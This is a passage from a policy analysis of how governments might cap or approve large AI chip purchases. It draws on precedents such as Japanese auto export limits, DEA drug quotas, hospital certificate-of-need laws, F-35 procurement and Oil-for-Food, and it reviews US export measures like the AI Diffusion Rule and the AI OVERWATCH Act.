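The number of cars in Feenstra's sample fell by about 3%, from 1.778 million to 1.721 million, but his measure of quality per car rose by about 6%. American car imports, adjusted for quality, therefore rose by nearly 3%. The limit applied only from April 1981, so the calendar-year figures include three months without it. They still matter for compute because they show how a limit on units can hold while the thing it is meant to limit keeps growing.

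A later comparison makes it more likely that the unit limit caused the upgrading. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, studied imports from 1979 to 1985, when Japanese cars faced the export limit but Japanese compact trucks faced a 25% tariff. The cars became substantially better equipped, while the evidence for the trucks was ambiguous. He estimated that the car restraint cost the United States more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. Buyers may not have wanted all the extra equipment. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* estimates that between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading was lost.

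Economists disagree about how much the restraint raised prices, and when. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) estimates the tax per car that would have produced the same prices as the export limit. The table uses its figures, which *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (Rysman, 2009) reproduces. Each year begins in April, and the limit includes utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico.

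| Year | Limit | Imports from Japan | Share of limit used | Equivalent tax per car | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1,832,500 | 1,833,313 | 100% | −$85 | $187 |
| 1983 | 1,832,500 | 1,851,694 | 101% | $1 | $248 |
| 1985 | 2,506,000 | 2,605,407 | 104% | $361 | $303 |
| 1987 | 2,506,000 | 2,377,383 | 95% | $1,558 | $353 |
| 1990 | 2,506,000 | 1,911,828 | 76% | $1,063 | $469 |

These estimates suggest that the restraint barely affected prices in its first three years, even though Japanese companies used the whole allowance. Levinsohn and colleagues give several possible reasons. High interest rates and a recession had reduced demand for cars. Companies could also ship cars early and store them until demand recovered. And because MITI based its allocations at least loosely on market share, a company might have exported cars mainly to protect its future allowance. A fully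 used quota is therefore weak evidence that the quota is limiting purchases.

The results for the late 1980s are harder to explain, because the estimated price effect was largest in those years even though imports had fallen below the limit. Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, used exchange rates to test whether the restraint was binding. If a cap fixes the number of cars, demand alone sets the price, so a stronger yen reduces the exporter's profit without changing what Americans pay. If the cap isn't binding, a stronger yen makes Japanese cars more expensive, and rival American cars then become more expensive too. She found that after 1986 a 10% rise in the yen raised the average price of American-built cars by about 1.2%, so the restraint was probably no longer binding. Her results for the earlier years were inconclusive.

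Aizcorbe's reading fits the import figures better. Levinsohn and colleagues infer the limit's effect from unusually high Japanese profit margins, some of which may have had other causes. The disagreement is a warning to anyone designing a cap, because economists with a decade of detailed sales data could not agree on when this one had worked.

They also struggled to show who gained. Rysman's summary of the 1999 study puts the loss to American consumers at 13, the gain in profits at 10 and the net loss at 3, with a standard error of 7.5. His slide gives these figures in millions of dollars, but they are almost certainly billions, since City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* reports American carmakers' profit gain as $10 billion. The net loss is well within the margin of error, but the transfer from car buyers to carmakers was large. Japanese companies also benefited, because a quota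 lets the seller keep the scarcity premium that a tariff would send to the government.

The effect on jobs was small at first. Feenstra estimated that the restraint added between 5,600 and 11,100 jobs in the American car industry in its first year, compared with more than 200,000 layoffs. Japanese companies also moved production to the United States, where the cars they built did not count towards the limit. Honda opened a plant in Ohio in 1982. By 1990, according to Aizcorbe, Japanese factories in America supplied nearly 10% of the light vehicles sold there, and the combined Japanese share of the market had passed 25%.

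A cap on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness, with worse consequences. The upgrading of cars only partly frustrated the policy, because a car with air conditioning still carries one family. A faster chip adds directly to the compute that the cap is meant to restrict. The cap's unit therefore has to measure whatever makes the purchase worrying. Officials would need to revise even a limit set in TPP when sellers started improving the features that TPP leaves out.

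### Controlled medicines: a cap that follows demand

The United States comes closest to a true procurement cap in its rules for medicines such as oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and amphetamine, a stimulant used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national production quota for each substance every year. It then gives manufacturing quotas to the companies that make the active ingredient and procurement quotas to the companies that buy it to make tablets or capsules.

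A tablet maker applies each spring for the following year's procurement quota. It must tell the DEA what it wants the ingredient for, how much it used in earlier years and how much it has in stock. The agency then decides how much the company may buy, and the company can ask for more if its needs change. With each order, the company must certify to the supplier in writing that the amount is within its unused quota, and the supplier may not fill the order without that certificate. The buyer and the supplier therefore both have a legal duty to respect the cap, and officials can compare their records.

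The system still failed to limit the supply of opioids. In a 2019 review, the Justice Department's Inspector General found that the DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis. The national oxycodone quota more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising. The DEA did not cut the quota sharply until 2017.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must set yearly opioid quotas high enough to meet the country's legitimate medical and scientific needs, which it estimates partly from past sales and prescriptions. When doctors prescribed too much oxycodone, sales rose, the estimate of medical need rose with them, and the agency approved a larger quota. Companies could therefore obey the limit every year without selling less. In 2018 Congress told the DEA to estimate how much of several opioids was being diverted to illegal use and to take that into account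 when setting quotas.

For 2024, the DEA began allocating procurement quotas quarterly instead of yearly. This in effect added a form of staged approval to the cap, because officials could review a company's production and stock before releasing its next allotment. It also made planning harder for manufacturers, who may want to make several months' supply of a medicine in one run and need all the ingredient at the start.

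The change came during a dispute about stimulants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall, a common amphetamine medicine, in October 2022, and some manufacturers and patient groups blamed the quotas. The FDA and the DEA replied in a joint letter in August 2023 that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota for 2022 and could have made about one billion more doses.

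That reply shows that the national quota was large enough, but individual quotas may still have limited some companies. Suppose one company has a quota of 60 but makes only 30 because of trouble at its factory, while another uses its full quota of 40 and could make more. Together they use only 70% of their quota, but the second company still can't fill the gap. We would need figures for each company, not just the national total, to tell whether this explains much of the stimulant shortage. A regulator can reduce the problem by taking back unused quota during the year and giving it to companies that can use it.

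For compute, taking back unused allowances would make a cap more generous, so a regulator should do it only if it wants buyers to reach the full total. The DEA, by contrast, has to protect patients from shortages as well as addiction. Medical need gives it a rough standard for the right amount, but there is no similar standard for how much compute a company should have. The DEA also deals with registered companies in a single country, while AI chips pass through several countries before they reach a data centre.

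The oxycodone case is most useful as a warning about whose forecasts officials use to set a cap. If they set next year's limit on AI chips from the buyers' own forecasts, the cap will grow with the build-up it is supposed to slow. The rule that ties H200 sales in China to sales in the United States has a similar weakness, because strong American demand automatically raises the Chinese limit. A cap is more likely to limit purchases if officials set it from their own estimate of the danger, publish the schedule for changing it, and check each year whether buyers would have bought more without it.

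## What happened when large purchases needed separate approval?

Governments can also judge large purchases one by one instead of setting a cap. American states have done this with hospitals since 1964, the Pentagon does it with weapons, and the UN Security Council did it with Iraq's trade from 1996 to 2003.

### Hospitals: permission to build and equip

In most American states, a hospital must get a certificate of need before it can add beds, open certain services or buy expensive equipment such as a scanner. New York passed the first law requiring one in 1964. At the time, insurers and the government generally paid hospitals according to their costs, so a hospital risked little by building too much. In what economists call a "medical arms race", hospitals competed for patients with new wings and machines rather than lower prices, and then had a reason to fill the extra beds.

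*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes how a federal act of the mid-1970s threatened to withhold money from states without a certificate-of-need programme. Within four years, all but three states had one. Congress repealed the act in 1986, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still had some form of review in January 2024.

The procedure can be slow. In Connecticut, an applicant must publish a notice in a local newspaper at least 20 days before applying. Officials then have 30 days to check that the application is complete, and that period restarts each time they ask for more information. A 90-day review begins only after that. Officials can extend the review by 60 days, and any three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. The filing fee for a billion-dollar project is $500 in Connecticut and $2 million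 in Massachusetts.

Most states review purchases above a dollar threshold. Conover and Bailey (2020) note in *Certificate of need laws* that the threshold is generally lower for equipment than for buildings, and that the strictest states review every machine of certain types, whatever its price.

Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate of Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, estimated how hospital investment varied with the presence of an early certificate-of-need programme, looking at beds separately from other spending. Total investment did not fall. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment, much as Japanese carmakers later responded to a limit on the number of cars by selling better-equipped ones. Salkever and Bice suggested that this happened because the laws and officials concentrated on beds, while hospitals still had the money and the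 internal pressure to expand.

Salkever and Bice warned against reviewing every project to prevent substitution, because officials would then have to examine many small ones. A chip regulator would face the same tradeoff, since a high threshold leaves room for substitutes and a low one gives reviewers too much paperwork. The 1976 result is also an average across states whose programmes varied considerably, so a few strict programmes may have done better than average.

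Hospitals also increased their investment before the laws took effect, according to a 1976 study by Hellinger listed in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*, which was compiled by opponents of the laws. Buying early can make a law look more effective than it is, because hospitals that already have what they wanted may invest less afterwards.

Later research found more evidence that the laws reduced hospital beds. Hellinger (2009) estimated that they had cut beds by about 10% and health spending by almost 2%. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that most studies point to fewer beds, but many of those studies compare states that also differ in other ways. Studies of states that repealed their laws are more convincing, and one of them, Conover and Sloan (2003), found no rise in beds per person after repeal.

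These findings may be compatible. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals a flat amount per diagnosis. Private insurers also became stricter, and an extra bed became much less profitable. The laws may have restrained hospitals in the 1970s but later allowed more than hospitals wanted to buy, in which case repeal would have changed little.

The evidence on spending is weaker. Conover and Bailey reviewed 90 articles and thought the laws most likely had no effect on total health spending. They estimated the laws' benefits in 2008 at $3.6 billion and their costs at $3.9 billion, with a 90% range from a net gain of $3.6 billion to a net loss of $6.0 billion. They give a 54% chance that the benefits are larger than the costs, but the average is a net loss because the losses in their model are larger than the gains. Their literature search stopped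 in 2010.

Capacity also moved to places and forms that the laws did not cover. One study in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review compared counties on either side of state borders where only one state regulated MRI scanners. The unregulated counties had 6.4 more scanners per million people. Hospitals in regulated areas also relied on mobile scanners that needed no certificate, until the state let them buy their own. Developers who rent compute because they can't buy chips do something similar.

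### How rivals used the hearings

Most states with these laws let other interested parties, including competing hospitals, argue against an application. Critics call this the competitor's veto. Only six of the 38 states that Courtemanche and Garuccio compare forbid outsiders to intervene.

Cavanaugh and Mitchell examined 262 applications filed in Kentucky between January 2019 and May 2023. Existing providers filed 76% of them, and over 60% of those qualified for a faster review in which rivals could not intervene and the applicant did not have to show need.

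| Type of review in Kentucky | Share refused | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Faster review | about 4% | not given |
| Full review, unopposed | 16% | 5.4 months |
| Full review, opposed | 57% | 10.2 months |

Opposition probably does not explain the whole difference. Hospitals are likely to fight the applications that threaten them most or look easiest to defeat, and officials might have refused some of those anyway.

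Refusal rates also understate the effect of opposition. In West Virginia, officials refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors opposed them. Nobody knows how many projects never reached the application stage. Across seven states, approval rates ranged from 78% in West Virginia to 94% in South Carolina, so the 80% chance of approval in the earlier chip example was near the strict end of what hospitals faced.

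Established hospitals may have wanted this protection from the start. Payton and Powsner's *Regulation Through the Looking Glass* traces the laws' origins to hospitals and to Blue Cross, the hospital insurer. But the laws restrict existing hospitals as well as newcomers. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose research the Kentucky Hospital Association paid for, find little evidence that the laws raised hospitals' prices or profits, but good evidence that they kept competitors out. After six states stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres, the number of centres per person rose by more than 40% on average, and by more than 90% in rural areas.

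Defenders of the laws see a benefit in keeping some of those centres out. Hospitals must treat emergency patients who cannot pay, and they cover the loss with profitable operations such as joint replacements. A surgery centre that takes only the profitable patients can push a struggling hospital into closing a department. Defenders see the law as offsetting a burden that the government has placed on hospitals, so they think it is a mistake to compare it with an ideal free market. There is very little research on whether the laws prevent closures.

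Defenders of the laws have better evidence on the quality of some care. Most estimates for outpatient procedures favour the laws, perhaps because reviewers check that a new centre can get a patient to hospital in an emergency. For operations done only in hospitals, most studies find no effect or a harmful one, but Conover and Bailey estimated that the laws prevented 1.1 deaths per 1,000 heart-bypass patients. This may be because concentrating operations in fewer hospitals gives each surgical team more practice.

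An AI regulator that held similar hearings would learn things from competitors that it could not easily find out alone. The hearings would also give the largest developers, which could afford more lawyers than a county hospital can, a way to delay newcomers. Competitors could raise the same kind of objection when a data centre needs a utility's approval to connect to the grid. One safeguard would be to accept evidence about security or safety but not about whether the market needs another large cluster.

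### Weapons: a small run before a large one

The Pentagon approves weapons purchases in stages. It first approves low-rate initial production, a limited run that begins during testing, and decides on full-rate production after the tests. The law, as published on FindLaw, lists three purposes for the limited run: to supply weapons for testing, set up a production base, and let output rise in an orderly way toward the full rate.

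Congress tightened the rules in 1989. Lawmakers were worried about how many weapons the Pentagon was buying before it knew that they worked, according to a mid-1990s report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under the law as PolicyRisk summarized it in April 2026, the official who approves a weapon's development also sets the size of the limited production run, and only that official can increase it. The run may exceed 10% of the planned total, but the Secretary of Defense must then give Congress a reason.

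The U.S. Code requires operational testing, in which the military tries out the weapon under realistic conditions, before a program can go beyond low-rate production. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must also report to the Secretary and to Congress before the final decision. A separate section, in force in August 2026 and printed in CustomsMobile's *Major systems and munitions programs*, requires realistic tests of whether a system can survive attack and whether munitions are lethal enough.

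A recent change gives Congress less information about the process. The Secretary has to explain a large limited production run in a Selected Acquisition Report, a regular summary of a programme's costs and schedule. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), the legal requirement for these reports was due to end after those for fiscal year 2023. But in its defence act for 2024, Congress made the Pentagon manage the F-35's upgrades as a separate subprogramme with its own reporting.

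### The F-35: over 900 aircraft before the decision

The F-35 is a fighter built by Lockheed Martin for the American military and its allies. The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470, ten per cent of which would be 247. Production began in 2006, according to GAO (2025), and the full-rate decision came in March 2024, so the "low-rate" phase lasted about 18 years. By then the programme had delivered more than 900 aircraft, which GAO says is over a third of all those planned.

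Much of the delay came from a simulator that was years late. The programme needed it for some of the required tests, which involved threats that could not be reproduced in real flights. The Pentagon certified the simulator in September 2023, completed the last 64 test scenarios and received a classified report on the results in February 2024. The full-rate decision followed a month later, but the factory had already been working at or near the full rate for several years.

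The approval requirement delayed the official decision but did almost nothing to slow purchases, because the law limited the move to "full-rate production" while the Pentagon could keep approving large annual orders under the old label. Stopping would have been expensive. By then a factory and a network of suppliers were in place, allied governments were waiting for aircraft, and pausing the line would probably have raised the price of each plane. The law itself directed the Pentagon to build up a production base before testing ended, and further orders became harder to refuse as that base grew.

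Defense One (2022) reported that GAO had objected that the programme was buying up to 152 aircraft a year before it had finished testing, and that every extra aircraft increased the risk of expensive retrofits. GAO warned again in 2024 that faults found late could mean redesigning the aircraft and fixing those already in service. It did not estimate the cost of the retrofits in either warning.

A problem with the engine gives some idea of what late discovery can cost, and shows how a finished design can make a known fault too awkward to correct. In 2008 Lockheed Martin found that the cooling system would need more air from the engine than its designers had expected. The company asked for a design change in 2013, but officials decided it was too late and accepted heavier wear instead. GAO estimates that this adds $38 billion to the programme's lifetime cost. That money is for maintenance rather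 than retrofits, and earlier operational tests might not have prevented the expense.

In 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft because the package of computer hardware and software they depended on, called Technology Refresh 3, was not ready. As in the earlier calculations about approval gates, blocking delivery did not slow production. Lockheed Martin kept building at the contracted rate and parked the finished planes, and by early 2024 it was in danger of running out of parking space.

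The Pentagon later accepted the aircraft with incomplete software. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* reports that the Pentagon withheld about $5 million per aircraft and tied part of the money to test results. Withholding some of the payment put less pressure on the company than refusing the aircraft, but officials were willing to keep using this penalty. With chips, the buyer is the one under review, so the equivalent might be a deposit that the buyer gets back after passing.

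### Oil-for-Food: a review every 180 days

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Civilians suffered badly, and in 1995 the Council agreed to an exception, the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell some oil and spend part of the revenue on food, medicine and other essentials. Sales began in late 1996. The resolutions behind the programme bound every UN member, so other governments had a legal duty to keep their companies within its terms.

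The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme ran in phases, usually of 180 days. For each phase, the Iraqi government submitted a plan for distributing supplies, and the UN Secretary-General had to approve it. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, the plan for the thirteenth phase covered 25 sectors and $4.93 billion. UN overseers reviewed the oil contracts, inspectors monitored exports, and buyers paid into a UN-controlled account.

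Until 2002, most of Iraq's import contracts went for separate review to the Security Council's sanctions committee, called the 661 Committee after the resolution that had imposed the sanctions. All fifteen Council members had a seat, and any of them could put a contract on hold. They mainly looked for "dual-use" goods, civilian items that could also help the military, such as certain chemicals or vehicles.

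Global Policy Forum, a critic of the sanctions, accuses the United States and Britain of using this power to block legitimate humanitarian contracts for political reasons. The two governments said they were keeping weapons materials out of Iraq. A single government could stop a shipment without persuading anyone else, and it suffered no loss itself if the goods turned out to be harmless. In May 2002 the Council reversed the procedure, so that only contracts containing items on its new Goods Review List had to go to the committee.

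Iraq could at first sell about $2 billion worth of oil per phase. The Council raised this limit to $5.256 billion in 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* records, and removed it in December 1999. By then Iraq had exported 1,488 million barrels in six phases, worth $20.7 billion according to the UN (2000), or about $14 a barrel. The main argument for removing the limit was that selling more oil would provide more money for food and medicine. The Council still controlled what Iraq could buy after 1999.

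The phases were supposed to give the Council a regular chance to end the programme. When it renewed the programme for 150 days in July 2001, it ordered a thorough review after 90 days and another before the 150 days ended. UN News' *Iraq* (2001) reports that the Council intended to look favourably on a further renewal if Iraq and the UN were carrying out the terms satisfactorily. The Council kept renewing the programme until the 2003 war. Ending it would have cut off supplies to millions of civilians, so the threat to do so was never very credible.

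Iraq meanwhile profited from contracts that had passed the review. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that the Iraqi government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments through the programme. Most of the money came from kickbacks on imports, involving more than 2,200 companies, and the rest from surcharges on oil.

Companies paid kickbacks to Iraq by inflating their contracts. A company selling $1 million worth of trucks, for example, would write the contract for $1.1 million, receive that amount from the account the UN controlled, and pass $100,000 back to Baghdad as a "service fee". The trucks were real and had no military use, so reviewers looking for weapons materials had no reason to object. Iraq could also choose its own suppliers and oil buyers, and it favoured those who would pay. It made far more by smuggling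 oil outside the programme, which neighbouring countries allowed and the Council largely tolerated despite its own binding resolutions.

The Council tried to stop the oil surcharges by controlling the price. If the official price was close to the market price, a buyer had little profit from which to pay Baghdad. Global Policy Forum blames this policy for a sharp fall in sales from late 2001, and the UN Security Council (2003) lists revenue shortfalls among the problems its committee was discussing. Stricter enforcement reduced the illegal income but also left less money for civilians.

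### Who decided, and what happened while they waited

| Case | Who held the gate | Main evidence | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | State planning agency | Forecasts of local need and rivals' objections | Substitution and lobbying by established hospitals |
| F-35 | Senior Pentagon official | Results of operational tests | Late tests and the cost of slowing the factory |
| Oil-for-Food | Security Council and its committee | Distribution plans and contract papers | Humanitarian need, members' politics and hidden payments |

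Whether a purchase could go ahead by default before review was complete mattered more than the quality of the evidence. The Pentagon had the best evidence, since it could test aircraft from earlier batches before buying more, but it kept buying while the tests ran late. A hospital could not build without a certificate, and an Iraqi contract on hold could not proceed, even if the reasons for the delay were weak. To avoid the Pentagon's problem, an approval requirement for chip orders would need a firm limit on what a buyer can acquire under its earlier permission.

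A default of "no" makes the reviewer powerful, so it matters who the reviewer is. The Pentagon was judging aircraft that it wanted. State agencies had no such stake in a new hospital, but they heard from competitors that had a stake in the decision. Members of the 661 Committee had their own quarrels with Iraq. A commerce department that also wants to increase chip exports would have a conflict of interest like the Pentagon's. Giving the decision to a safety agency would reduce that conflict, but the agency would have little reason to avoid delays. Requiring the agency to decide by a deadline and to explain refusals in writing would help, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

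The F-35 simulator also has a close parallel in AI. If approval for a second tranche of chips depends on safety tests that don't exist yet, the developer will have a data centre, staff and customers by the time the tests are ready, and officials will be under pressure to let it continue. Officials should have the tests working before they approve the first tranche.

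## Which limits have governments set on AI chip purchases?

The most complete design so far for limiting AI chip purchases is the 2025 framework from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set one cap for each country and a separate, rising cap for each approved company. BIS never enforced it, and the United States has since handled large purchases mostly through individual licences and deals with foreign governments.

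### Three groups of countries

The rule put countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations, including the United States, and 25 embargoed ones, including China. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), formed a middle group. Low-risk countries could generally buy unlimited chips and embargoed countries could buy almost none, so the caps mattered only for the middle group.

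A buyer in a middle-group country could get chips in three ways. The first was the yearly exemption of about 1,700 H100s. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's text, which counts purchases from all sellers together and assigns them to the buyer's ultimate parent company. A buyer therefore couldn't multiply its allowance by using several dealers or subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify to each seller that it had not used up the allowance, much as an American tablet maker does when ordering a controlled ingredient. Sellers had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

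Larger purchases needed a licence and counted towards the country's quota of about 50,000 H100s for the three years from 2025 to 2027. If the country's government gave Washington security assurances, BIS could double the quota to about 100,000.

The quota was the same for every country in the group, so India's was no larger than Malta's. Across 120 countries, the quotas add up to about six million H100s, but most of those countries would have bought very few. The cap would have limited purchases in only a handful of countries with money and plans for large data centres.

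BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed toward a country's quota, leaving out purchases under the exemption. A hundred companies in one country, each using its full exemption, could have bought about 170,000 H100s in one year, more than three times the country's quota for all three years.

Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered. This made it harder for a company to reserve part of the quota for chips it had no plans to buy. But the order could be conditional on the licence, so a company risked little by ordering early. Companies would probably still have rushed to claim the shared quota, as happened in fisheries.

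### A rising cap for approved companies

The third way was for a company to become a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS had checked in advance. The company then didn't need a licence for each shipment and had its own cap in each country where BIS had approved it. The table shows how that cap would have grown, with the rule's TPP figures converted to H100s.

| Period | Company's cap in one country | Equivalent in H100s |
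|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 million TPP | 120,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

These figures limited the chips a company held at one time, so chips it lost, broke or resold no longer counted. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that they were also separate from the country's quota. By 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times as much compute as the basic quota allowed for all the unapproved buyers in the same country combined.

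The cap would have grown eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. At Ansari's growth rate for frontier training, a developer's needs would have grown sixteenfold over that period, so a developer that started at the cap would have ended with half of what it needed. The rule was generous to approved companies but still likely to slow the fastest-growing ones, at least in any single country.

Approval required a company to meet American government security standards, have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. The company also had to report its chip inventory and current customers every six months and let officials inspect its records on site. Its government needed an arrangement with the United States.

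The cap then rose on a set schedule. BIS could revoke a company's status for breaking the conditions, but no official had to approve each increase, so the build-up would have continued unless BIS intervened.

Companies from low-risk countries could apply for a different status, which limited where they put their compute but not how much they bought. They could place no more than 25% of their compute outside low-risk countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

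An American company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. If it had grown to two million, each of those limits would have doubled, so a company could have gained permission to put more compute abroad by building more at home.

### Why the rule never took effect

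BIS said the rule would give industry a predictable three-year plan and reduce the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) describes the rule's main aim as preventing misuse of American technology for purposes such as weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. The rule tried to restrain some large clusters, but only in countries that Washington didn't fully trust, so an American developer could build a cluster of any size in the United States.

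Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. BIS said the rule burdened companies with unnecessary requirements, stifled American innovation and offended trading partners by giving them second-tier status. Several large American technology companies had complained that the rule held back their business without solving the security problem, although other AI companies supported it.

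The diplomatic complaint is easy to understand, because the low-risk group included ten European Union members but left out the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, both American allies in NATO. The claim about innovation is harder to judge because the caps never applied.

In May 2025 BIS said that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations until the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally removed it. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* and much of the legal commentary treated the rule as already rescinded in May 2025. Because BIS did not enforce the quotas, there are no records of how buyers responded to them or of whether BIS could have kept an accurate count.

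The remaining restrictions depend mainly on the chips' destination and the buyer's nationality. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with a parent company from China or another embargoed country. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list of countries. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS thought chips sent to these five were more likely than usual to be diverted, but it exempted chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. In most other countries, a buyer can order as many chips as it can afford, unless they are for a company from an embargoed country.

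### The draft ladder of 2026

The worldwide rule that the Commerce Department drafted in early 2026 would have made approval depend on the size of the order again. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes its steps. An order of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received a quick review. The buyer for a medium-sized installation would have needed clearance from the department before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose its business activities and accept inspections. For 200,000 or more GB300s, the top step, the buyer's government would probably have had to negotiate directly with Washington, and the operator would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

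Alper and Nellis report that the requirement for government assurances starts at a much lower level, and the department never published a final text that would settle the question.

The department gave no explanation when it withdrew the draft in March, but an official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early stage. The rule that BIS issued that November has no tiers based on order size.

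The investment condition would have worked differently from a cap. If an operator had to match every dollar it spent abroad with a dollar in the United States, a $10 billion data centre in Europe would have required another $10 billion for American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware describes this as doubling the cost, which somewhat overstates the burden, since the operator would also own valuable infrastructure in the United States. An operator that could afford both would have built more in total than it had planned. One with only $10 billion could have spent $5 billion in each place, which would have moved half of its planned investment to the United States without reducing the total.

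### Approvals for the Gulf states

The Commerce Department was reportedly trying to turn its dealings with the Gulf states into a general policy. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences that let the American companies Nvidia and Cerebras supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required the same dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States.

Both countries were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so their companies' licences can be roughly compared with its quotas. Even if a GB300 did only twice the work of an H100, the 35,000 GB300s that G42 and Humain could each buy in November 2025 would equal 70,000 H100s. At that rate, each company's licence was larger than the basic quota the rule had set for its whole country through 2027, but smaller than the doubled quota available in return for government assurances.

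G42 was released from its limit early, while Qatar had a total that covered several years. Because the two followed no common schedule, a Gulf buyer could reasonably conclude that its next allowance depended more on its government's relations with Washington than on how it had used the last one.

These are all approvals or plans, and actual deliveries can differ widely from them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, as of May 2026, none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. The Gulf figures are for chips the companies had permission to buy, and the number in use could be much lower.

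### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block exports of advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the version that a House committee approved in January 2026 sets two thresholds for chip power. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not send chips above the higher one to countries of concern.

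The Commerce Department would have to send each licence for chips between the two thresholds to Congress for 30 days before granting it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress could stop the licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within that time. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports instead that two committees would have to approve each licence, but Roll Call also describes a power to block licences.

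Because Congress would only have the power to block a licence, the licence would go ahead if Congress did nothing for 30 days. The president could also veto a joint resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop the sale. The review would give opponents of a sale time and information, but it would probably stop very few sales by itself. The outright ban on the most powerful chips would restrict China far more than the review.

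The bill would also require the Commerce Department to certify that an export would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, which could act like a cap. In a shortage, officials could not honestly certify this, and exports to China would have to stop. Strong American demand would therefore tighten this limit, whereas it loosens the existing 50% rule for the H200.

An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, went further. It would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers first and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq. The Senate included it in its defence bill for 2026, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it. The certification in the AI OVERWATCH Act revives part of this requirement.

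The House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, although David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. That version would also have revoked existing licences and halted new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for AI exports, MS NOW reports. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks' office, announced that the Act was part of the Senate's defence bill for 2027.

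By early December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the bill but looked likely to. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century.

Accounts of the ban in the revised bill still differed. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier about drafts then in circulation, describe the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent. A permanent ban would make investing in Chinese suppliers much more worthwhile for a Chinese developer than an 18-month ban, which might mean waiting for chips that were already ageing.

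### Limits on a government's own companies

None of these American measures is designed to slow the worldwide build-up of compute. The Diffusion Rule was meant to keep large clusters in trusted hands, and the Gulf terms and the draft ladder would bring investment to the United States. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers first, which only changes who gets the chips when they are scarce. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) makes it American policy to support the spread of American AI technology around the world. Banks likewise defended the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to win an AI race with China.

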